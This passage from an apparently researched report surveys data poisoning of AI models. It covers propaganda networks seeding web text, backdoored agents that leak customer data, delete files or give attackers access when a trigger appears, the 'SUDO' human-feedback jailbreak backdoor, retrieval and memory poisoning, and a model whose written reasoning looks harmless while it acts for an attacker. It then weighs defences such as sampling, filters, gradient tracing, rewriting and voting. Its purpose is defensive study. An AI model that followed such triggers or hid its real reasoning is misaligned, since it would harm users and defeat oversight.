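The 92.7% result took about 500,000 documents. By Graf and colleagues' estimates, an attacker relying on comments would have to post on about 13 million pages to get that many into the data. A well-funded organisation with its own websites might reach that number more easily than a lone attacker.

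### Propaganda networks and activists

Pro-Russian propagandists appear to be trying something similar. The monitoring company NewsGuard counted 3.6 million pro-Kremlin articles from the Moscow-based Pravda network in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder reported that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed mainly at AI systems, a tactic that critics call "LLM grooming".

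Leaked documents show similar ambitions at another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which is under US, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg obtained 73 of the agency's internal documents, which InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises. They describe plans to influence both search engines and chatbots with imitation Wikipedias and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. At least three of the imitation Wikipedias went online before the hosting company blocked them.

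It is much less clear that any of this has changed a model. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network was known to have spread, and they repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. Because the questions were all about those stories, the figure is not a rate for ordinary questions. Many chatbots also search the web while answering, so they can repeat an article they have just found even if no developer trained on it. In NIST's terms, an attacker who reaches a chatbot this way has resource control and may have no control over the training data.

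Later studies also mostly concern search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations of such sources, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions.

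The network may matter more on obscure topics. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, which tracks disinformation, tested two models on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI attributes this to the models finding those sites when they search.

To measure an effect on training, researchers would have to turn off search and compare models trained with and without the network's pages. The closest existing test is Graf and colleagues' experiment with rival companies, in which fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect in the largest model. Grok 4 apparently learned jailbreaks from X during training, but nobody is known to have posted them for that purpose.

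Activists who object to AI companies' use of their work, or to AI itself, have also tried to poison the data that crawlers collect. Nepenthes, a program released in 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages that can be filled with nonsense. Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in 2026, asks site owners to feed crawlers code with subtle errors. There is little public evidence that either has harmed a released model.

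Random nonsense is unlikely to have much effect, because training mostly averages out scattered errors. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the gibberish always followed the same trigger. Some developers also have a language model rewrite collected text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Plausible errors, such as those in code or medical advice, are therefore more likely to survive, though correct text on the same subject may outweigh them.

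### Controls on collection

Each control on collection blocks some routes and leaves others open.

| Control | Route it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hashes | Expired domains | Discards items that changed for innocent reasons |
| Randomised or delayed snapshots | Brief edits to Wikipedia | Slower snapshots, or extra work for trusted editors |
| Removing comments | Comments on other people's pages | Loses genuine discussion |
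| Blocking known bad sources | Known propaganda sites | Constant upkeep, and some useful text lost |
| Removing duplicates | The same text copied many times | Computing time |

Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' publishers, who then added image hashes to six of them so that users can reject any image that has changed. Carlini's team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

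Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also rejects many harmless images because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online. LAION-400M's publishers made the check optional, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

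A developer running an ordinary web crawl usually has no trusted earlier version of a page to compare with. If it hashes the pages it collects, it can detect only changes made after the hashing.

**Randomised or delayed snapshots.** Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes for frontrunning. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so an attacker would not know when to edit. Since volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to undo vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. This would catch about 90% of malicious edits, while a five-minute delay would catch 50%. Neither fix would help with a false statement that no editor notices. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning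 weakness before the paper came out.

**Comment removal.** Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip comments from pages or filter them separately. Developers could also compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. Website owners could help by requiring people to log in before commenting. The publishing software WordPress ran 85.2% of the pages with comments, and its default settings allowed anonymous posts in the team's tests, so changing those defaults could make a large difference.

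**Source lists.** *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde built a model for 34 European languages. Tilde used a blocklist to exclude websites linked to Russian propaganda but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those associated with geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Deleting whole topics inevitably removes honest writing on them too.

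In *SWARM* (2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages according to whether each supported a common Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the pages that did, because many were on mainstream sites. The study did not examine a training set, but a crawler would collect many of the same kinds of page.

A developer could go further and collect only from a list of approved sources. This would exclude most of an attacker's own websites, but it would also exclude most of the web. The developer would have to check the list regularly, because an approved domain can expire and pass to an attacker.

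**Deduplication.** Removing duplicates limits an attacker who publishes the same article on hundreds of sites. Tilde's software marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had appeared in earlier text. Checking billions of documents this way takes a lot of computing. Tilde's English dataset was too large for it, so the company relied on the original publishers' deduplication.

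Deduplication does little against varied text. In Graf and colleagues' test, it removed none of the planted comments, because the tool compared whole documents and each comment was on a different page. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents would also be hard to catch this way, since a language model wrote each one separately.

If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, a control that removes a high percentage of them may still fail. Suppose an attacker gets 25,000 gibberish documents into a crawl and the developer removes 99% of them. The remaining 250 would have been enough to plant the backdoor in every model size that Souly and colleagues tested.

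## Accepting fine-tuning data, human feedback and reference documents

After pretraining, far fewer bad records can change how a model behaves. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, it took about 500,000 poisoned pretraining documents to make an agent issue the attacker's command half the time on a single try. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues made a different agent leak customers' details in 97% of tests with only 100 poisoned fine-tuning records (*Malice in Agentland*, 2025). The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but there are good reasons to expect fine-tuning attacks to need fewer records. A fine-tuning record shows the model how to act in a situation it will meet in use, while a web page teaches this only indirectly. There is also less training afterwards that could overwrite what the model learned.

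This data is harder for outsiders to reach, because developers make it, buy it or download it from a source they have chosen. It comes from four main kinds of supplier:

- contractors, who write example answers and compare the model's outputs
- users, whose conversations and ratings some developers collect
- other companies, which sell datasets or publish them free
- other models, which produce examples more cheaply than people can

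An attacker has to become one of these suppliers, break into one, as in the Mercor breach, or influence what one of them records.

### Example answers and agent recordings

A developer who wants to train an agent needs recordings of an agent at work, which list what it saw at each step and what it did next. Fine-tuning teaches the new model to take the same actions in the same situations. In a poisoned recording, the trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a web page or the output of a program, and the next action is one the attacker chose.

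Boisvert and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, first tested an attack in which the attacker supplies recordings directly. They collected about 4,000 successful recordings of a large model handling simulated retail customers, added poisoned ones meant to plant a backdoor, and fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on the mixture. The backdoor made the agent send the customer's private details to an outside server. It never worked with 40 poisoned recordings and worked in 1% of tests with 80, but it worked in 97% with 100. A developer who tested a small number of poisoned recordings and saw no effect could therefore badly underestimate the effect of adding slightly more.

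In a second setting, where the agent browsed websites, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with 454 poisoned records out of about 45,000. The trigger was text meant for screen readers, which a person looking at the page would not see. The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones.

Boisvert and colleagues also found that an outsider with no access to the dataset can poison it. Developers often let a strong "teacher" model browse websites or use tools unsupervised, then train a cheaper model on recordings of what it did. If an attacker hides instructions in a page and the teacher follows them, that recording can become a training example. In two further checks on the web task, language models labelled each recording with a goal and kept the ones that seemed to achieve it, but 1,242 poisoned records still reached a dataset of about 54,000. The model trained on that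 dataset followed the same hidden instructions in 92% of tests.

#### Microsoft's tests on coding agents

Coding agents make the possible damage worse because they can run commands on a programmer's computer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make such agents run an attacker's code. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the post, study this kind of attack in detail in *Kerkoporta*.

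Syros and colleagues recorded a large model solving about 2,400 programming tasks and fine-tuned two smaller models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on the recordings. In the poisoned recordings, the agent read a keyword and then deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or gave the attacker access to the computer. The team paired each poisoned recording with a matching clean one without the keyword, so that the models would learn to attack only when the keyword appeared. They then tested the models on tasks similar to the training tasks and on five software projects that were not in the training data.

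| Poisoned recordings, relative to the 2,400 clean ones | Success on similar tasks | Success on new projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (up to about 240) | Above zero in some cases | 0% |
| 25% (about 600) | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50% (about 1,200) | 86–100% | 84–95% |

The top row comes from tests of the command-leaking backdoor only. Boisvert and colleagues needed a much smaller share, probably in part because they tested their retail agent on the same kind of task it was trained on. A contractor who supplies a few percent of a dataset may therefore be able to plant a backdoor that works on familiar tasks, but one that works more widely seems to need a much larger share. Poisoned recordings and their matching clean ones together made up about half of the most heavily poisoned dataset. An attacker who trains and publishes the finished model, as Syros and colleagues assumed, can include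 as many of these recordings as the attack needs.

The attack also left evidence in the data that a reviewer could have spotted by reading the agent's reasoning. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned recordings included remarks in which the agent noted the trigger and decided to respond. When the team left out those remarks, the attack's success rate on new projects fell from 95% to 1% in the smaller model and from 84% to zero in the larger one. But Syros and colleagues caution that one of them, Giorgio Severi, had already helped train a model that produces an attacker's output while its written reasoning looks harmless.

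Further training on clean tasks did not remove these backdoors. Syros and colleagues trained the smaller model for 12 rounds on programming tasks, with a program marking its answers, and the backdoor's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. Boisvert and colleagues got a similar result with the retail agent, which became better at its job while the attack still worked in more than 99% of tests. They point out that the marking checks only whether the agent finishes the task. The trigger never appears during this training, so nothing penalises the model's response to it.

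### Human ratings and the reward model

Developers cannot pay people to judge every answer a model produces in training. Instead, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A false rating can therefore affect the scores of many answers that no person reads.

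The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual method, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the probability that a rater prefers A is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. A dishonest rater who marks the worse answer as better pushes both scores in the wrong direction. If the rater does this only when the prompt contains a certain word, the reward model can learn to score worse answers higher whenever that word appears.

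Rando and Tramèr first demonstrated this attack on a complete training process in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They took about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. In some, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. A version with 7 billion weights, trained on unaltered comparisons, agreed with the human choice in 73% of test pairs. After the researchers altered 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them), agreement fell to 42.5% on prompts containing "SUDO", so the model favoured the harmful answer more often than not. On prompts without the word, it was as accurate as before.

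Passing the backdoor on to the language model took about ten times as many false ratings, roughly 5% of the data. Once the model had the backdoor, adding "SUDO" to almost any harmful request could get a harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr suggest two reasons why this stage took more false ratings. The language model writes its own answers at this stage, so the attacker cannot give it harmful text to copy. The training method also has to tolerate a lot of honest disagreement between raters, which may make it tolerate some false ratings too. A backdoor limited to one topic, murder, required false ratings in only 3% of the data.

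#### Why 5% is not a safe limit

Later work found attacks that need fewer poisoned comparisons. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons planted a backdoor in a model trained with DPO. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a way to reduce the number of false ratings an existing attack needs to produce the same reward model.

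An attacker who supplies both example answers and ratings can do more harm with less poisoned data. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models on 24,500 example answers, 4,500 of which were refusals of harmful requests. They replaced some of the refusals with harmful answers to prompts that ended in a trigger phrase, then trained the models on ratings, some of which were false.

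The table shows how often the trigger produced a harmful answer from the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion weights, after DPO.

| Refusals poisoned | Ratings poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The 0.5% in the last row is only about 23 example answers. Combining poisoned answers with poisoned ratings mattered even more when there was a separate reward model. Poisoning 5% of the ratings had almost no effect by itself, but in the larger models it revived a backdoor that the example answers had planted and clean ratings would have suppressed. A developer who tested each dataset separately would therefore have passed both.

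Clean ratings suppressed the backdoor in this case, but clean practice did not do so in the coding and retail agents. This is probably because the ratings were about harmfulness, so they discouraged the behaviour that the trigger was meant to produce. Developers can also avoid ratings altogether for tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics, so that a dishonest rater has nothing to falsify. This does not help with questions of tone, judgement or safety.

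There is little public evidence that dishonest raters have done this to a released model. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies the same kind of attack on image generators, notes that companies collect ratings from large online workforces, but only assumes that an attacker is among them.

### Documents and memories the system reads while running

Before answering a question, many AI systems search a collection of documents for related passages and put the best matches into the model's input. An attacker who can add a page to the collection can change the answers without training the model.

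Suppose a company's assistant answers staff questions from an internal wiki, and someone adds a page with a false bank account number for a supplier. The next employee who asks how to pay that supplier may get the attacker's account number, even though the model is working as designed. One such page is enough if the search ranks it highly for that question.

Some assistants also save notes from one conversation to use in later ones. Microsoft calls it "AI memory poisoning" when an outsider plants instructions or false facts in these notes and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. In O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains that a malicious instruction in a conversation usually stops working when the conversation ends. A planted memory can still affect the assistant weeks later, in a conversation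 that has nothing to do with the attacker.

Boisvert and colleagues tested their hidden instructions on models that had not trained on the poisoned recordings. These models leaked private data in 17% of retail tests and 41% of web tests, compared with 100% and 92% after training on the recordings. A model may detect that an instruction to leak private data is suspicious. A false account number looks less suspicious, so planting one could well succeed more often.

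| | Poisoned weights | Poisoned document or memory |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | After training | As soon as the system retrieves it |
| Which answers it changes | Those where the trigger is present | Those for which the system retrieves it |
| Where the evidence is | Spread over a great many numbers | In text that people can read |
| How to undo it | Go back to an earlier model | Delete the text and everything copied from it |
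| Whether a new model helps | Yes | Often not, since it reads the same text |

Testing a model before release will not reveal a page that someone later adds to the reference documents, and the hash of the weights will still match. The organisation should log which passages the system retrieved for each answer, so that investigators can trace a wrong answer to its source. It should also check those logs before using them as training data, because a page that caused one wrong answer could otherwise affect the weights too.

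### An intake procedure

An organisation can handle all three kinds of material with much the same procedure.

1. **Identify each supplier.** Attach to every record the name of the person who made it as well as the company. For recordings made by a model, note which model it was and which pages it visited.
2. **Restrict write access.** Let suppliers deliver records but not edit them after delivery. Hash each delivery on arrival, and have a member of staff add it to the dataset. Do not let web pages or incoming emails write to an assistant's memory without the user's approval.
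3. **Have a second person label a random sample.** Choose the sample after delivery, and hide the first person's labels from the second.
4. **Cap each supplier's share**, counting example answers and ratings together.
5. **Keep old versions** of every dataset and model, so that the organisation can withdraw a supplier's records.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes that provenance records do not establish that a system behaves safely. Someone therefore still has to look at the contents. Automatic filters can help, but the four that Boisvert and colleagues tried missed most of the poisoned recordings in all but one test.

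As a further precaution, Rando and Tramèr suggest having different people write the prompts and rate the answers. In the dataset they used, the same person did both, so a dishonest rater could insert the trigger and reward the harmful answer. If the jobs were split, an attacker would have to control both.

#### How many records to check

Suppose a supplier delivers 10,000 example answers and has falsified 1% of them. If the organisation checks n records at random, the chance that it picks no false ones is about 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, it needs:

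0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore has to check 299 records. The number would be almost the same for a delivery of a million, but it rises if the second person sometimes fails to recognise a false record.

| Chance of catching the supplier | Sample if the checker recognises every false record | Sample if the checker recognises 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 230 | 287 |
| 95% | 299 | 373 |
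| 99% | 459 | 574 |

The organisation needs a sample of this size from each supplier. If it spread 300 checks evenly over 20 suppliers, it would check 15 records from each and have only a 14% chance of catching the dishonest supplier. Checkers should also see exactly what the model will see, including any hidden text on a web page.

Ratings are harder to check because honest people disagree. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists difficult questions, a shortage of experts and consistent differences between raters among the causes of disagreement. Suppose two honest raters disagree on a quarter of comparisons, and a dishonest rater reverses 1% of the ratings. The disagreement rate rises only from 25% to 25.5%. Detecting that rise with 80% reliability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 47,000 comparisons.

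It is much cheaper to have a third person examine each disagreement and look for a pattern, such as the same odd phrase in several prompts. The second rater will agree with a quarter of the reversed ratings by chance, so the sample has to grow from 299 to 398. About 100 of the 398 would go to the third person, who still has to tell a false rating from an unusual opinion.

#### Limiting and withdrawing a supplier's records

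Capping each supplier's share of the dataset makes sampling more effective, because a supplier with fewer records has to falsify a larger percentage of them to plant the same number. To plant 100 false records, the number that backdoored the retail agent, a supplier with 10,000 records has to falsify 1% of them. If a 5% cap on a dataset of 40,000 limits that supplier to 2,000 records, it has to falsify 5%, which a sample of 59 would detect 95% of the time. The cap does not stop poisoning by itself, since 2,000 records is still 20 times the number used against the retail agent. It should apply to the combined records of everyone under the same ownership or control, or an attacker could get round it by opening several accounts.

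If the organisation catches a dishonest supplier, deleting its records will not repair a model that has already trained on them, and further training on good data may not either. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored web agent again on the same dataset with every poisoned record removed, and the attack still worked in every test. The organisation should go back to the last model from before the supplier's first delivery and repeat the later training without the supplier's records. If the supplier provided ratings, the organisation also has to retrain the reward model.

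## Screening data and limiting what one bad record can do

Checking a few hundred records by hand works only if false records are common enough to appear in the sample and a person can recognise them. Software can check every record. Developers can use it to find and delete bad records before training, or they can change the training so that a few bad records have little effect.

### Outlier filters

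An outlier filter deletes records that look different from the rest. One well-known version, spectral signatures, has four steps.

1. A model turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for records with similar content.
2. The filter averages all the embeddings and subtracts the average from each.
3. It finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and scores each record by its distance from the average along that direction.
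4. It deletes the records with the highest scores.

If 100 records contain the same strange phrase and the same answer, they tend to lie far out in the same direction and get high scores. The filter therefore depends on poisoned records resembling each other and differing from clean ones. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) note in *Follow the Gradient* that this filter and several similar ones were designed for classifiers, where the poisoned examples share a label and form a separate cluster.

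*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler filter, which compares how often each word appears in a suspect dataset and in a trusted one. It flagged every record containing the nonsense trigger "BadMagick" and no clean ones, but it found nothing in a second poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes.

Pictures with captions have the same problem. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), a poisoned picture can match its caption as well as a clean one, and be just as typical of the dataset. *SCOUT* (2025) describes a filter that trains a temporary model on the data and measures how strongly each word pushes that model towards a particular answer, rather than how odd the word looks. It can therefore detect a trigger that fits its context. The filter suits models that choose from a fixed list of answers better than models that write freely.

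### Language models as judges

A developer can also have a language model read every record. The developer writes instructions describing what counts as harmful, the model scores each record, and software deletes the records that score worst. Reddy and colleagues, for example, had a model with 8 billion weights rate records for safety from 0 to 5.

A judge assesses meaning, so it can catch poison that a word count misses. When Draganov and colleagues told their judge what to look for, it caught every poisoned record in the dataset about Israeli dishes. A version without such hints caught every "BadMagick" record, but also flagged 7.8% of the records in a clean dataset. At that rate, a dataset of 52,000 records with 100 poisoned ones would produce about 4,000 false alarms. Even if the judge found all 100, only about one flagged record in 41 would be poisoned. The developer could tolerate deleting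 them all, but would have to read many of them to find out which supplier was dishonest.

Screening records one at a time can catch only harm that is visible in a single record. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Hidden traits in ordinary-looking text

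A model trained on another model's output can pick up a trait from it even when the output has nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and Draganov and colleagues build on their work. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists developed the same preference. The effect nearly disappeared when the student came from a different model family.

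*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) later found the same effect in prose. A teacher model that preferred a certain animal paraphrased text without changing its meaning, and a student model was trained on the paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Both models again started from the same weights.

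Draganov and colleagues got a trait to pass from one model family to another. They prompted Google's Gemma 3 to feel warmly about one of four targets, such as the United Kingdom, and had it give short answers to general requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that a judge found favourable to it. The remaining answers looked harmless. One described an API as "A software intermediary."

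Other models trained on these answers still developed a preference for the target. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite thing of that kind. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Target | Random 10% of records deleted | Word filter | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 80% | 66% | 44% |
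| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 88% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 52% | 56% | 44% |

The judge was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned records. Paraphrasing seems to have helped somewhat, though not enough to rely on. Each score comes from only about 50 questions, so differences of ten points or so may be due to chance.

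Spectral signatures and three other filters based on embeddings also failed, but this was a harsh test for them because the datasets contained only poisoned records, so there was no clean majority for the poison to differ from. This does not explain the failure of the word filter, which had a clean version of the dataset for comparison, or of the judge.

The strength of this attack depended on the percentage of poisoned records, whereas the gibberish backdoor needed a nearly constant 250 documents regardless of the dataset's size. Poisoning 2,000 records out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Capping each supplier's share of the data should therefore help against this attack. Draganov and colleagues also tested only likes and dislikes, which are much less dangerous than an agent that runs an attacker's commands.

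### Tracing behaviour back to training records

Instead of looking at what a record contains, a developer can estimate what it does to the model. The estimate uses gradients. Let g(z) be the gradient of the model's error on record z, meaning how fast the error changes as each weight changes. One training step of size η on that record changes the weights by −η g(z). For an example b of bad behaviour, the model's error then changes by approximately:

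−η g(z) · g(b)

If the product g(z) · g(b) is positive, training on z makes the model more likely to produce b. The developer collects examples of the bad behaviour, computes this product for every training record, and inspects or deletes the records where it is highest. Influence functions, an older and more elaborate method, estimate how a model's output would change if someone added or removed a training example, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains.

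Gradients for a large model take a lot of memory and computing time. Reddy and colleagues compressed them and used only the model's last four blocks of layers. Using a small model to compute the gradients, they scored 939,343 fine-tuning records in about an hour on eight GPUs.

They first tested the method on models that had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, had begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The test was whether gradients could pick out the programs responsible from a set of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones. In one model, a random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In another, this happened only 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

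Even with the better result, finding one bad record among 100,000 clean ones would take a lot of searching, because an average of 13,500 clean records would score higher than the bad one.

Deleting many records at once is more practical. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and removed the fifth of its records most closely aligned with unsafe answers. They trained three small models on the rest, and a standard jailbreak attack became less successful against all of them.

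| Model | Full dataset | Fifth removed by a judge | Fifth removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The models mostly kept their other abilities. The experiment shows that gradients can be used to find harmful records that a judge misses. But nobody had deliberately poisoned Tulu 3, so the experiment doesn't show that this works against an attacker who expects it.

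Tracing requires an example of the bad behaviour, or at least a good guess at it. A developer who has never seen a backdoor in action has no b to put into the formula. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, tries to avoid this problem by comparing records' influence before and after reversing sentiment, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. For now, tracing is probably most useful after an incident, when investigators know what the model did and want to find out which supplier's records caused it.

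### Rewriting every record before training

A developer who cannot tell which records are bad can rewrite them all. A trigger often depends on exact wording, so a paraphrase may destroy it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026) describes a version of this defence. For each training record, the software finds the most similar examples in a collection of harmless ones. It gives the record and these examples to a language model and asks for a safe rewrite. Fine-tuning then uses only the rewritten records.

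They tested the defence against five kinds of backdoor in four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | 40.2% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples as well | 30.7% |

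The full method cut attack success by more than half, but left it at 44.6% in the most resistant case, Llama 3.1 8B. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that adding harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, though the theorem does not quantify the increase.

The examples mattered more in a second test, which had no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the same models on 5,000 records, 2% of them harmful. This training raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B complied with from 2.1% to 72.0%. The full method reduced that to 33.4%, while ordinary paraphrasing left it at 73.3% because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful answer is still harmful.

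To test whether rewriting lowers quality, they rewrote a clean fine-tuning dataset and compared models trained on the original and rewritten versions on seven standard tests. Average scores with the rewritten data were the same or up to 2.4% higher, and no single score fell by more than 1.2 points. In a timing test on one model, rewriting lengthened the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. The seven quality tests cover general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Quality could fall more with a dataset of legal clauses or drug doses, where exact wording matters.

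Rewriting is therefore a reasonable precaution against triggers that depend on wording, but it does not reliably remove hidden traits. It also gives the rewriting model control over every record. If that model has an unwanted trait and shares its starting weights with the model being trained, its paraphrases could pass the trait on, as the dolphin experiment showed.

### When clean data makes weak poison work

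All these methods treat a record as harmful or harmless in itself. A developer could go further and fine-tune a small test model on a supplier's data to check for problems. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that poisoned data can pass this test and then take effect once the developer mixes it with clean data.

Researchers told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A second copy of the model that trained only on these lists never answered in German, even when a question mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

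Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps had no effect, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with a number task. Training can attribute the hidden trait to either, and tends to choose the number task because it is the more prominent feature. An ordinary question about something else contains no number task, so the trait does not appear. The clean lists show number tasks without the trait, which leaves only the name to explain it. Their formula for the share of the trait that the student shows is:

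L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how difficult it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned records alone give a rate of about 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean records raises it to 76%. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the formula explains the pattern but does not predict exact rates.

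The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In one experiment the team fine-tuned an image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label "7". The classifier then misread 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the German backdoor. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the backdoor. The language experiments used only two small models, and nobody has tested the effect in pretraining.

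A developer testing a delivery of data should therefore train the test model on the mixture it plans to use, as well as on the delivery alone. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a supplier's standard template, before mixing datasets. They have not tested this, and the developer would need to record who supplied what in a separate file.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

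*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the damage from poisoned data without assuming what the poison looks like. It splits the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. The models then vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.

The hash of each record determines which part the record goes into, so adding a record cannot move the others. Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. Adding or removing one record then changes only one part, and therefore only one model and at most one vote.

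Suppose answer A gets n_A votes and the runner-up, B, gets n_B. The worst thing an attacker can do with one record is to turn a vote for A into a vote for B, which reduces A's lead by two. After r such changes, A has n_A − r votes and B has n_B + r. If A wins ties, it still wins as long as:

n_A − r ≥ n_B + r, so r ≤ (n_A − n_B) / 2

With 250 parts, suppose 170 models vote for A, 60 for B and 20 for other answers. Then r can be as large as (170 − 60) / 2 = 55. That many poisoned records can bring the vote to 115 to 115. If ties go to the answer that comes first in a fixed order, A still wins when it comes before B. If B comes first, the guarantee covers only 54 poisoned records.

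These figures are for added or removed records. Altering a record counts as removing one and adding another, since the new version may land in a different part, so a limit of 55 added or removed records allows only 27 alterations. Even when all 250 models vote the same way, the limit is no more than 125 added records.

Using more parts raises that ceiling but leaves each model with less training data. Levine and Feizi's results show how much this depends on the task. The last column gives the number of records that could be added or removed with the method still guaranteeing a correct answer for half of the test images.

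| Task | Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
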